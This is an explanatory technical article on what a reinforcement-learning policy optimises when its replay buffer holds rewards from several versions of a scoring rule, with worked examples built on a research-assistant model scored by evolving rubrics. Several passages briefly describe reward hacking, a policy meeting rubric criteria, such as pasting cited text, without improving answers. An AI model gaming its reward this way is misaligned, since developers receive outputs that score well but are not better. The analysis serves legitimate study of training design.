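# What a policy optimises when its training buffer holds rewards from several reward versions

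## How does one buffer come to hold rewards from several versions?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Many such systems keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, because collecting new experience takes time and computing power. The buffer usually stores each piece of experience with its reward. If the developers change the scoring rule during the run, the buffer will hold rewards from both the old and new rules, and the algorithm will learn from both.

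In some settings, but not all, such a run favours the behaviour that does best on an average of the rules, weighted by each rule's share of the data.

### The basic terms

Suppose developers are training a language model as a research assistant. Someone asks it whether grapefruit juice interferes with a heart drug, and at each point the model can search the web or write its answer. The *situation* is the question plus whatever the model has found so far. The *action* is the search or the answer. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which here is the model itself. The *reward* is the number the scoring rule gives after an action, for example 0 for a search and between 0 and 1 for a finished answer.

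Since rewards can come late, training algorithms work with the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, an immediate answer would earn 0.5, and an answer after one more search would earn 0.8. Answering now has a Q-value of 0.5. Searching earns no reward itself, but its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it is the better move. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use these definitions in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, and note that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1 because every answer has a finite length.

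A replay buffer stores *records*, each of which holds a situation, an action, what followed and the reward given at the time. An *on-policy* method learns only from records that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. An *off-policy* method can also learn from records that another policy produced, such as the same model a thousand updates ago. Replay needs an off-policy method, or at least one that tolerates slightly old data.

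### One record from collection to reuse

Suppose the developers score the research assistant with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a second language model (the judge) checks one by one. The numbers below are invented. At step 1,000, the assistant answers the grapefruit question by pasting long passages from its sources. The rubric gives credit for claims that match their citations, and pasted text matches perfectly, so the answer earns a reward of 0.9. The training system stores the question, the answer and the reward, often along with the step number and the probability the policy assigned to the answer.

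At step 1,200 the developers notice the pasting and add a criterion against it. The same answer would now earn 0.3. At step 1,300 the system draws the old record from the buffer. Its stored reward is still 0.9, so the update makes pasting more likely.

Off-policy methods often correct old records for changes in the policy. The usual correction multiplies a record's influence by the ratio π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s), the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. The reward does not appear in this ratio, so the correction does not account for a change in the scoring rule.

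*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes the general set-up, in which one reward function, or *reward version*, R₀ applies until time T₀, then R₁ until T₁, and so on. Each record carries the score from the version in force when the system collected it, so the spread of collection times in the buffer (its *age distribution*) determines how many records each version has scored. A version's *share* is the fraction of training draws whose reward came from that version. It depends on both the age distribution and the rule for drawing records. If 7,500 of 10,000 records predate the change at step 1,200, and the system draws all records with equal probability, the first version has a share of 75%. That share falls as new records arrive, at a rate that depends on how the buffer discards old ones.

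### Why developers change the reward during a run

One reason is that a learned scoring rule goes out of date. Developers often score answers with a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike the ones people compared, and it can exploit the model's mistakes. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, periodically collecting fresh human feedback and updating the reward model, as costly and slow. Each update starts a new reward version.

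Rubrics can change far more often, and *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good argument that they should. A fixed rubric may be too strict early in training, when nearly every answer fails, and too easy later, when nearly every answer passes. Both are bad for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method that samples a group of answers to one question and computes an *advantage* for each, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A rubric that no longer separates good answers from better ones also leaves room for *reward hacking*, where the policy meets the criteria without improving the answers.

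Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, revise the rubrics at every training step. Their system trains a model to write long, cited research reports, and each question has its own list of criteria, starting from a set that a language model wrote with the help of a web search. A step then goes as follows:

1. The policy produces several answers to a question.
2. A second language model compares these answers and writes new criteria. Some are for strengths that the existing list misses, others for faults such as copying retrieved text word for word.
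3. The judge scores the same answers against the permanent starting criteria plus the current list, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. The system deletes criteria on which all answers scored alike and keeps only those whose scores varied most.

The revision comes before the update, and the answers that prompted a new criterion are also the first scored against it. The published algorithm neither stores older answers nor rescores them. Shao and colleagues' "rubric buffer" holds criteria, not answers. Answers used in training can lag the policy by at most one step, because generation and training run in parallel.

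They also ran a small test that shows how sharply two versions can disagree. They trained a model on a single request for a survey paper on a technical subject. The only starting criterion was that the answer mention the first paper in the field. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which that criterion didn't address. The evolving rubrics soon included penalties for irrelevant code, and answers with code became rarer.

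Ding and colleagues train the rubric writer alongside the policy. At each step, the policy produces M answers, the rubric writer produces N rubrics, and a judge fills in an M-by-N table of scores. An answer's reward is its average score across the N rubrics. The rubric writer is rewarded for, among other things, criteria that spread the answers' scores apart. The algorithm then updates both models within the same step, using that step's answers.

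In Li and colleagues' system, each step compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the top answer appears to be gaming a criterion, a judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. Otherwise, the judge looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion. The policy update uses the revised rubric. Breaking a prohibition sets the whole reward to zero, so an answer that scores 0.9 under one version can score zero under the next.

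Other systems change the reward more slowly. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria once they stop separating answers, and periodically revises rubrics that many questions share. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum points fixed, so rewards stay between 0 and 1. This is convenient for training, but an algorithm couldn't tell from a score of 0.8 alone which version produced it. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate system despite the name, stores useful criteria and applies them to each new group of answers.

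### How far language-model training reuses old answers

For a changing rubric to produce a mixed buffer, the run must also reuse old scores, which most language-model training does not do. Yang and colleagues call current practice "overwhelmingly on-policy", meaning that the model writes fresh answers and the algorithm discards them after a few update steps.

Training runs reuse answers to save time and computing. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates that writing answers takes around 80% of total training time. In its experiments, *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) found that a well-designed buffer greatly reduced the computing used for generation without hurting the final model. The paper attributes the neglect of replay to a widespread belief that good results need fresh data, which these findings challenge.

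Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built an early example for mathematics in *RLEP*. They trained a model for 400 steps, had it write 64 answers to each question, and kept only those that a checker verified as correct. Then they restarted training from scratch. For every question, the new run mixed 2 of the stored answers with 16 fresh ones and computed advantages over all 18 together. The best accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 38.2% to 39.9%, and the new run reached the old run's peak by step 135 instead of step 380.

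Tian and colleagues reuse answers within a single run. Up to half of each training batch can be answers the algorithm has already trained on, and in their experiments these count at half weight. The buffer accepts only answers from the latest version of the model or the one before it. Throughput improved by up to 2.06 times over competing systems, with comparable or better performance. They tested the method on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result.

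Other replay systems keep older data. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) holds answers for up to ten training steps. An automatic checker gives each answer +1 or −1, and the buffer stores the advantage computed from those scores. Its authors note that refreshing a stored advantage requires generating the whole group again, so the original value stays in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stores whole sequences of actions with their rewards, on tasks that include web-search questions and the puzzle game Sokoban, and draws sequences less often as they age. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) keeps a small buffer of recent answers, also with checkable results.

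In all of this work, "stale" means that the policy has changed since it generated the records. Most of these systems use a fixed answer checker, which would give an old answer the same score today, so their buffers hold only one reward version, however old the records are.

None of these systems both changes its grader and replays old scores. The ones that rewrite rubrics score fresh answers, and the ones that replay answers mostly rely on fixed checkers. For language models, then, the mixed buffer is a plausible inference from two practices that developers have so far reported separately. If rubrics changed at every step, a batch would contain two reward versions even under the strict age limit in Tian and colleagues' experiments. If half the batch is replayed answers given half weight, and all answers are of similar length, the replayed answers carry 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25), or a third, of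 the weight in the update.

Robotics offers closer examples. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in a robot-folding contest, in which a model predicts the chance of success during each attempt. The system stores each prediction and never recomputes it, even though the model changes between rounds of training. The match is partial because these predictions are used to compute the advantage and are not rewards. The clearest case is *PEBBLE* (2021), which trains simulated robots from human preferences. Its reward model changes while the buffer still holds scores from earlier versions, and the method solves this by rescoring the records.

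### The averaging claim

Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the reward versions and w₁, w₂ and so on for their version shares, which add up to 1. The *averaging claim* is that training on the mixed buffer optimises

R̄(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

In the grapefruit example, the assistant can either paste passages or write its own summary with citations. The summary scores 0.6 under the first rubric and 0.8 under the second.

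| Answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average at shares of 75% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted passages | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Own summary | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The current rubric scores the summary much higher than pasting, but pasting still has the higher average score and will until the first version's share falls to 62.5%, when both answers average 0.675.

If the claim holds, a run with a mixed buffer still has one objective, which can be written down from the reward versions and their shares and changes as the shares do. The average would be the run's *effective reward*, the single reward function whose optimisation gives the same policy as training on the mixture. Suppose an auditor finds the assistant still pasting at step 1,300. Training has failed by the current rubric, but judged against the average it has worked as it should, and the old scores in the buffer are at fault. If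 the claim fails, there may be no single reward function to judge the model against, and the auditor has to ask what the algorithm did with each group of records.

The average in Ding and colleagues' system is safer because the system scores every answer against every rubric and averages the scores before the algorithm receives a reward. Each record in a replay buffer has only one score, from one reward version. The pasted answer from step 1,000 has a score of 0.9, a similar answer from step 1,250 has a score of 0.3, and no record has a score of 0.75. The training algorithm would have to produce any average from the separate scores.

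## When does training on the mixture optimise a weighted average of the rewards?

Training on the mixture optimises exactly the weighted average of the rewards, R̄, in one textbook case, Q-learning with a lookup table. Q-learning is an off-policy method that keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it slightly with every record it draws. The table has one entry for each situation and action. If each reward version's share of the records is the same for every entry and stays constant over time, the estimates converge to the Q-values of R̄. The proof has three steps.

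### Returns add up across versions

Fix a policy and let it act. Each run produces a chain of situations and actions, and only the policy and the environment determine which chain occurs. The reward versions merely score it. Suppose version 1 gives a chain the return G₁ and version 2 gives it G₂. Since a return is a sum of discounted rewards, the terms regroup:

w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ = Σₜ γᵗ [w₁R₁(sₜ, aₜ) + w₂R₂(sₜ, aₜ)]

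The right-hand side is the return of the same chain under R̄. The equality holds for every chain, so it also holds for the expected return. The policy with the highest expected return under R̄ therefore also has the highest weighted sum of expected returns under the separate versions.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same fact for a different problem. They wanted to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour, which usually leaves many candidates, so their method produces a probability distribution over reward functions. For a fixed policy they write the values of all situations as

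V = (I − γT)⁻¹R

where R lists the reward of each situation, T holds the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. The expected value over all the candidate rewards is thus the value under the mean reward, and the policy that is optimal for the mean has the highest expected value. A planner who knows the distribution can replace it with its mean.

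Probabilities and version shares are both non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the result transfers directly. (The theorem also says that this policy minimises the expected shortfall from the optimum, however one measures the shortfall. The proof supports that when shortfalls are simply added up over situations, but the averaging claim needs only the linear step.)

The versions do have to combine as a weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which another rule changes which action is better. One action leads, with equal chances, either to 3 points per step on the first objective and none on the second, or to the reverse. The other action leads to 1 point per step on both. The first action has the higher average on each objective, 1.5 points per step against 1. But if a run's score is, for example, the product of its two totals,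 the first action always scores zero and the second is better.

The proof depends only on how scores combine across reward versions, so it doesn't matter how each version computes them. Li and colleagues' prohibitions make the reward far from a weighted sum of criteria, but the algorithm still receives one number per answer.

### A squared-error fit settles on the mean

Suppose the buffer holds four scores for the pasted answer to the grapefruit question: 0.9 three times from the first rubric and 0.3 once from the second. The table has room for one number, q. Under squared error, the best q minimises

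0.75(q − 0.9)² + 0.25(q − 0.3)²

The slope of this expression is 2q − 1.5, which is zero at q = 0.75, the weighted mean. For any set of scores r with mean r̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (q − r)² = (q − r̄)² + average of (r − r̄)²

Only the first part depends on q, so the mean always minimises the squared error. The second part is the disagreement between the scores, which is 0.0675 here. Two conflicting rubrics would look much like ordinary noise to a developer watching the training loss. As Ramachandran and Amir note, minimising absolute error would give the median instead, which is 0.9 in this example.

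Q-learning doesn't solve this minimisation in one go. For a reward with nothing after it, each draw changes the entry by

q ← (1 − α)q + αr

where α is the learning rate. If α is 1/n on the nth update, q is the plain mean of all scores drawn so far. If α is constant, q never quite stops moving. With α = 0.1 and the four scores above, it wanders around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Averaging ten draws before each update cuts that to about 0.02.

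*Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (Lim and Lee, 2023) proves a related result for evaluating a fixed policy with a lookup table. It bounds the error left by a constant learning rate in terms of the sizes of the buffer and the mini-batch (the records drawn for one update), so developers can control this error by adjusting the two sizes.

### Q-learning puts the two together

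When an action has consequences, Q-learning has to account for later rewards too. It draws a record with situation s, action a, reward r and next situation s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)

The second term is the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current table. Some of the records for this entry carry rewards from version 1 and some from version 2, so the first term averages to R̄(s, a). The second term has nothing to do with versions. All records use the same table, and if the environment hasn't changed, old and new records lead to the same next situations with the same probabilities p. The updates therefore balance out when

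Q(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

with the sum running over all next situations s′. This is the Bellman optimality equation, the standard definition of the optimal Q-values, written for R̄. It has only one solution. Apply the right-hand side to any two tables and the largest difference between them shrinks at least by the factor γ, so repeating it brings every starting table to the same place. The greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each situation, is then optimal for R̄. The averaged reward is the effective reward of the run, although the algorithm never calculates it.

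Training on the mixture gives a different result from training once on each version and averaging the two tables. Suppose pasting scores 0.9 under the first rubric and 0.3 under the second, the assistant's own summary scores 0.6 and 0.8, and both options are available only after a search. The assistant can instead answer immediately and score 0.7 under either rubric. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first version makes up 75% of the mixture.

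| Reward used in training | Answer at once | Search first | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 alone | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 (then paste) | Search |
| Version 2 alone | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 (then summarise) | Search |
| Mean of the two separate tables | 0.7 | 0.7875 | Search |
| Mixed buffer | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 (then paste) | Answer at once |

Each rubric alone would train the assistant to search. The mixture trains it to answer at once, because after searching it has to choose between pasting and summarising for both rubrics, and the better choice averages only 0.75.

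### Does Q-learning with replay reach this point?

Q-learning optimises a weighted average of the rewards when the buffer no longer changes. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning on a fixed batch of records converges to the optimal Q-values of an artificial environment built from the batch. In that environment, the probability of each next situation is its frequency among the records. The paper assumes one reward function, but the same reasoning applies to conflicting rewards, and the artificial environment's reward is then the mean of the stored scores.

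*Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) gives the closest published result for a buffer that keeps changing. In its algorithm, each update uses a replayed record with probability v and fresh experience otherwise. The effective reward is a mean of the possible rewards, weighted by how often each one reaches the learner through replay or fresh experience. So if half the updates use replay, and 75% of the replayed scores come from an old version, that version has a weight of 37.5% in the average.

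The algorithm converges with probability 1 under three conditions:

- The replay probabilities settle to a limit.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- Every action is tried infinitely often in each situation that keeps coming up.

The first condition is the one that matters for a mixed buffer. The table that the algorithm is converging towards changes as the replay probabilities change, and the proof shows that the estimates converge to it once the probabilities settle.

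Szlak and Shamir change a policy by changing which experiences are replayed, without touching the reward function. In one of their grid worlds, risky moves give a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, while ordinary moves give −1. A risky move's average reward is +20, and standard Q-learning takes the direct route, which includes risky moves. Their replay rule favours moves with highly variable rewards and, for those moves, the worst outcomes. If half the updates for a risky move were replays of −100 and the rest were ordinary samples, its average would fall to −40. The policy trained with this rule takes a longer route around the risky moves. This is good evidence that the learner optimises the average of the rewards it samples, even when that differs from the environment's average.

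The theorem assumes that fresh rewards always come from one distribution, which a version change violates. After the last change the assumption holds again, and the old scores enter only through the replay probabilities, so the argument should carry over. But if the old records gradually disappear, training in the limit optimises only the newest version of the reward. It continues to optimise a weighted average only if the old version keeps a share of the buffer, as it does when the buffer is frozen or reserves room for old data.

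*Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021), a companion paper, covers the simpler case of uniform draws from a buffer of unlimited size, with M replay updates after every K real steps. It identifies the main difficulty of such proofs, which is that errors from replay, unlike those from fresh experience, don't average out to zero, because the mean reward in the buffer differs from the true mean. With one reward version, this gap closes as the buffer grows. After a version change, the gap also includes the old version's share of the buffer times the difference between old and new scores, and it closes only as that share falls.

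The convergence times the paper guarantees are very long. At a discount factor of 0.9, each stage of the proof cuts the error by 5% and can triple the number of updates. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 45 stages, which multiplies the worst-case time by something like 10²¹. Real runs are much quicker, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the table will converge while the shares stay constant.

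For methods beyond Q-learning, *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers* (2022) shows how the statistical properties of records sampled from a buffer depend on those of the records put into it. It uses this result to prove that an actor-critic algorithm, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value, converges.

### The conditions

The exact result needs six things.

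1. *A lookup table.* All scores for one situation and action must meet in a single entry. A neural network has no separate entries, and may be able to tell old records from new ones.

2. *Full coverage.* The buffer needs records of every action in every situation. In Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem, a pair with no records simply keeps the value it started with. Neural networks can do worse, by assigning unrealistically high values to actions they have never seen. In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, two learners used the same algorithm and trained on identical records, but only one of them had collected the records. The other performed much worse in every trial.

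3. *Unchanged dynamics.* An action must have the same consequences in old and new records. Otherwise the second term of the target is a mixture too, and Q-learning solves for an environment that may never have existed. This is a live concern for language-model agents. The buffer in *HarnessX* (2026), for instance, holds runs from successive versions of the model and also of the harness, the software around it.

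4. *Squared loss.* Other losses settle on other summaries of the scores, such as the median.

5. *Equal shares everywhere.* The proof uses the same weights for every situation and action. If the shares vary from entry to entry, the table still settles on a weighted average at each one, but the result is no longer R̄.

6. *Stable shares.* The shares must hold still for long enough for the estimates to catch up.

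The last condition is hard to meet. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, an entry needs 44 updates to lose 99% of its initial error, even when there are no later rewards to consider. If draws are spread evenly, a table with 10,000 entries needs 440,000 updates. If the buffer holds a million records and each new record replaces the oldest, an old version's share falls by 44 percentage points in that time with one draw per new record. With ten draws per new record, it falls by 4.4 points, and the average is a reasonable approximation.

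Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, discusses the same problem for systems that add guidance rewards and revise them during training. Revision makes each stored reward "an artefact of the moment of collection". Storing the exact reward the learner received doesn't give it a steady target, because each batch still mixes rewards from many stages of training. The review found no controlled study comparing ways of storing such rewards. The averaging result therefore rests on proofs for small idealised problems and on experiments such as Szlak and Shamir's that change the replay weights but not the reward.

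### How the discard rule sets the shares

Suppose a system collected a million records before a rubric change and n records since.

*First in, first out* removes the oldest record whenever a new one arrives. After n new records, the old share of a buffer with capacity C is 1 − n/C. With a capacity of a million, the old share is 75% after 250,000 new records and zero after a million.

*Random eviction* removes a record chosen at random. An old record survives each arrival with probability 1 − 1/C, so after n arrivals the old share is (1 − 1/C)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/C). The old share is 78% after 250,000 new records and 37% after a million. In theory, a few old records can survive for a very long time.

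*A uniform sample of all history* gives every record ever collected an equal chance of being in the buffer. The old records' share of the buffer is therefore their share of all history, 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + n). It starts at 80%, falls to 50% after a million new records and 10% after nine million, and never reaches zero.

In the grapefruit example, pasting has the higher average reward until the share of records scored under the old rubric falls to 62.5%, and the discard rule also determines how long that takes. The rule in the last row of the table keeps all the records but draws older ones less often. The chance of drawing a record falls by a factor of e for every million records that arrive after it.

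| Rule | Old share after 250,000 new records | After 1,000,000 | New records until the summary overtakes pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 75% | 0% | 375,000 |
| Random eviction | 78% | 37% | 470,000 |
| Uniform sample of all history | 80% | 50% | 600,000 |
| All history, weighted by age | 69% | 27% | 322,000 |

A million records is a realistic buffer size. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, found that researchers used it almost by default, for tasks ranging from Atari games to a physical robot arm. They also note that a large buffer delays the effect of new experience. With m records and one uniform draw per step, the chance that a new record is replayed within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For a million records, that is about 1% after 10,000 steps and only 63% after a million steps, when a first-in, first-out buffer discards the record. The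 first scores from a corrected rubric can therefore go unused for a long time.

Zhang and Sutton's remedy is to put the newest record into every batch. In their experiments, a batch of ten consists of nine random draws and the latest record, so at least a tenth of each batch comes from the current reward version. If 75% of the buffer comes from old versions, their share of the batch is 0.9 × 75% = 67.5% on average.

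Language-model buffers tend to be much smaller. *HarnessX* uses a first-in, first-out buffer that holds C runs and gains s new runs per round, so no run stays longer than C/s rounds. If the buffer held 1,000 runs and gained 100 per round, for example, an old rubric's share of the buffer would fall by 10 percentage points per round and reach zero after ten rounds.

It isn't always best to drop old records quickly, because fewer records mean noisier estimates. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out the trade-off for robots whose dynamics change, and the arithmetic is the same for rewards. If a fraction ρ of the data is old, and old measurements are off by M on average, the estimate is off by ρM. Restricting the data from N records to the newest w removes some of this bias but adds noise.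 If σ is the noise in a single measurement and the newest w records are all fresh, the restriction pays off when

M > σ√(1/w − 1/N) / ρ

If an answer has four scores and three of them are old, dropping the old ones helps when the rubric change moved the score by more than about 1.15 times the noise. With forty scores, thirty of them old, the threshold falls to 0.37 times the noise.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They halved the strength of a simulated walking robot's actuators and compared training on the full buffer with training on the 10,000 newest records. After a permanent change, training on the recent records gave an average return of 323, compared with 177 for the full buffer. The full buffer did better when the actuators kept returning to their original strength, by 481 to 290, and when nothing changed, by 936 to 735. A random sample of 10,000 records from the whole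 history did worse than the full buffer in both settings where they tried it. Such a sample has the noise of a small buffer and the bias of a large one. For rewards, this suggests discarding old scores after a large, permanent revision, and keeping them if the revision is slight or the developers may reverse it.

### Weighting records by age

Exponential down-weighting keeps old records in the buffer but samples them less often. Ma and colleagues designed their method for a changing policy, but it also reduces the share of old reward versions in the samples. A record's priority is a base value multiplied by e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is its age in training steps and τ is usually 500. With τ at 500, the priority halves about every 347 steps.

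The draws change more slowly than that because the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6, which gives that chance a half-life of 578 steps. If the base values are all equal and the buffer reaches far back, an old version's share of the draws d steps after a change is about e^(−0.6d/500), or 55% after 500 steps and 30% after 1,000.

Prioritised replay usually weakens the effect further with a correction that gives frequently drawn records less weight in the update. With the exponent of 0.4 that Ma and colleagues use, a record's total influence, meaning its chance of being drawn times its weight, has a half-life of about 960 steps. In the full form of the correction, the exponent rises to 1 during training. The two adjustments would then cancel out, and old and new records would have equal influence however rarely the system drew the old ones. The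 proof depends on each version's weight in the average, and a version's share of the draws can be a poor guide to that weight.

The base value causes a different problem because, in these experiments, it is the size of the reward, so a version that gives high scores is drawn more often. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of old and new scores, all of the same age. For the pasted answer, which scored 0.9 under the old version and 0.3 under the new one, the old version would get 66% of the draws. For the assistant's own summary, which scored 0.6 and 0.8, the old version would get 46%. This violates the condition of equal shares unless the full correction is on.

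The best rate of decay depends on the task. On the simpler version of Sokoban, the peak score was 2.30 with τ at 500 and 1.50 at 1,000, but at 1,500 it fell to −0.90, as bad as with no decay. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, 1,000 was the best of the three. These runs had a fixed reward, so a τ that suits the policy could still leave an outdated rubric with a large share of the mixture.

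### A version's influence is its share times its spread

Adding the same number to all of a version's scores changes the average but not which answer wins. Only differences between scores matter. For two answers a and b to the same question, the difference in averaged reward is

R̄(s, a) − R̄(s, b) = w₁[R₁(s, a) − R₁(s, b)] + w₂[R₂(s, a) − R₂(s, b)]

so each version contributes its share multiplied by the gap between its own two scores. At shares of 75% and 25%, the first rubric favours pasting by 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 and the second favours the summary by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Pasting wins by 0.1. If the second rubric had used a scale from 0 to 10, its contribution would have been 1.25 and the summary would have won easily. The old rubric would then have needed a share of more than 94% to prevail.

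With many answers, the natural measure of the gap is the *spread*, the standard deviation of a version's scores across the answers. Suppose an old rubric has 90% of the records, but nearly every answer passes it, so its spread is only 0.03. A new rubric has the other 10%, with a spread of 0.3. Multiplying share by spread gives influences of 0.027 for the old rubric and 0.030 for the new one, so the new rubric matters slightly more. Shao and colleagues' system keeps the criteria on which scores vary most, so its later versions would probably have a large influence for their share if someone combined it with replay.

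Constant bonuses are not harmless when the policy can decide how many steps to take. If a new version adds 0.1 to every step, including searches, and makes up 25% of the mixture, each extra search adds 0.025 to the averaged reward, so the assistant has a reason to keep searching.

Some more complicated revisions don't change the best policy. *Potential-based shaping*, which Bahrpeyma reviews at length, gives each situation a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward. If the potential is zero at the end of a run, these additions cancel over the whole run except for the potential of the starting situation, so they can't change which policy is best. A weighted average of these terms has the same form, with the averaged potential as its Φ. So if two reward versions differ only in their potentials, and all six conditions hold, the mixed buffer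 has the same optimal policy as either version alone.

Reward normalisation can change a version's influence even when nobody revises the rubric. Many systems divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, and Bahrpeyma notes that doing this to a combined reward can change the relative weight of its parts. In a replay buffer, the effect depends on when the system divides. If it divides before storing, a score from a period when rewards varied widely enters the buffer smaller than the same score from a period when they varied little. If it stores raw scores and divides them all by the current estimate, the versions' scores keep their original proportions. Dividing each version's scores by that version's own standard deviation would give every version the same spread, and only then would a version's influence depend solely on its share of the buffer.

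## What if old and new experience come from different situations?

The averaging proof holds only if each reward version's share of the records is the same for every situation and action. Real buffers rarely meet this condition, because an earlier policy chose the actions while the first version was in use. That policy met different situations and made different choices than the current one, so some parts of the buffer hold mostly old scores and others mostly new ones.

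Suppose the research assistant's buffer holds 10,000 answers to the grapefruit question, 7,500 scored with the first rubric and 2,500 with the second. The early policy usually pasted passages, and the later one usually wrote its own summary.

| Answer | Old records | New records | Share of the first rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted passages | 6,750 | 500 | 93% |
| Own summary | 750 | 2,000 | 27% |

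The first rubric's version share is 75%, which is wrong for both answers. A lookup table responds to the *local share*, the fraction counted only among records of one situation and action. Let d₁(s, a) be the fraction of version 1's records that have situation s and action a, and d₂(s, a) the same for version 2. The local share of version 1 is then

w₁(s, a) = w₁d₁(s, a) / [w₁d₁(s, a) + w₂d₂(s, a)]

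This equals w₁ everywhere only if both versions scored the same mix of experience.

Each entry in the table settles on the mean of its own scores, so Q-learning optimises

R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s, a)R₁(s, a) + w₂(s, a)R₂(s, a)

This is still a single reward function. If the local shares stay constant, the earlier proof works with R_eff in place of R̄, and the run has an effective reward. But the weights differ from place to place and depend on what earlier policies did. With the rubric scores used before (0.9 and 0.3 for pasting, 0.6 and 0.8 for the summary), pasting averages 0.86 and the summary 0.75, and no single weighting of the two rubrics gives both averages.

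Both are also higher than the 0.75 and 0.65 that equal shares would give. This will probably be common, because a learning policy takes an action most often while the current version rewards it well. The records of that action therefore come disproportionately from the version that scored it highest.

### Evidence from robot data with missing rewards

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula for a different purpose. They had a few records with rewards and many without, and gave every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, zero. This makes a buffer with two reward versions, the true one and one that is always zero. If f(s, a) is the share of records at (s, a) that are labelled, the effective reward is f(s, a) times the true reward. When f is the same everywhere, this only rescales the true reward,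 which doesn't change the best policy.

They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled records and about a million unlabelled ones. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policy that collected the data. Higher scores are better.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros for the rest | True rewards for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
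| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

The zeros barely lower the score when the same kind of policy collected both sets, but in the last row they cut it from 38.9 to 9.9, which is worse than ignoring the extra data. Version shares alone can't explain this difference, because the true reward's share is about 1% in all four rows.

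The row with medium and expert data fits the local-share account less well, because the zeros did little harm even though the two sets differ. This is probably because the learning algorithm keeps the policy close to the data, which is enough to perform well when 99% of the data comes from an expert. The experiments therefore support the local-share account but don't test it cleanly.

### Both versions prefer A, and the mixture prefers B

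If the mix of reward versions differs between actions, it can change which action has the highest average reward in the buffer, even when every version ranks the actions the same way. Suppose the buffer holds 100 records each of actions A and B.

| Action | Old score | New score | Old records | New records | Mean in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 90 | 1.9 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 8.1 |

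Both versions put A ahead by one point, so every weighted average of them does too. The buffer puts B ahead by 6.2 points, because most of B's scores come from the generous version and most of A's from the strict one. In the grapefruit example, some weighting of the rubrics ranked the answers in the same order as the buffer, but no weighting does so here.

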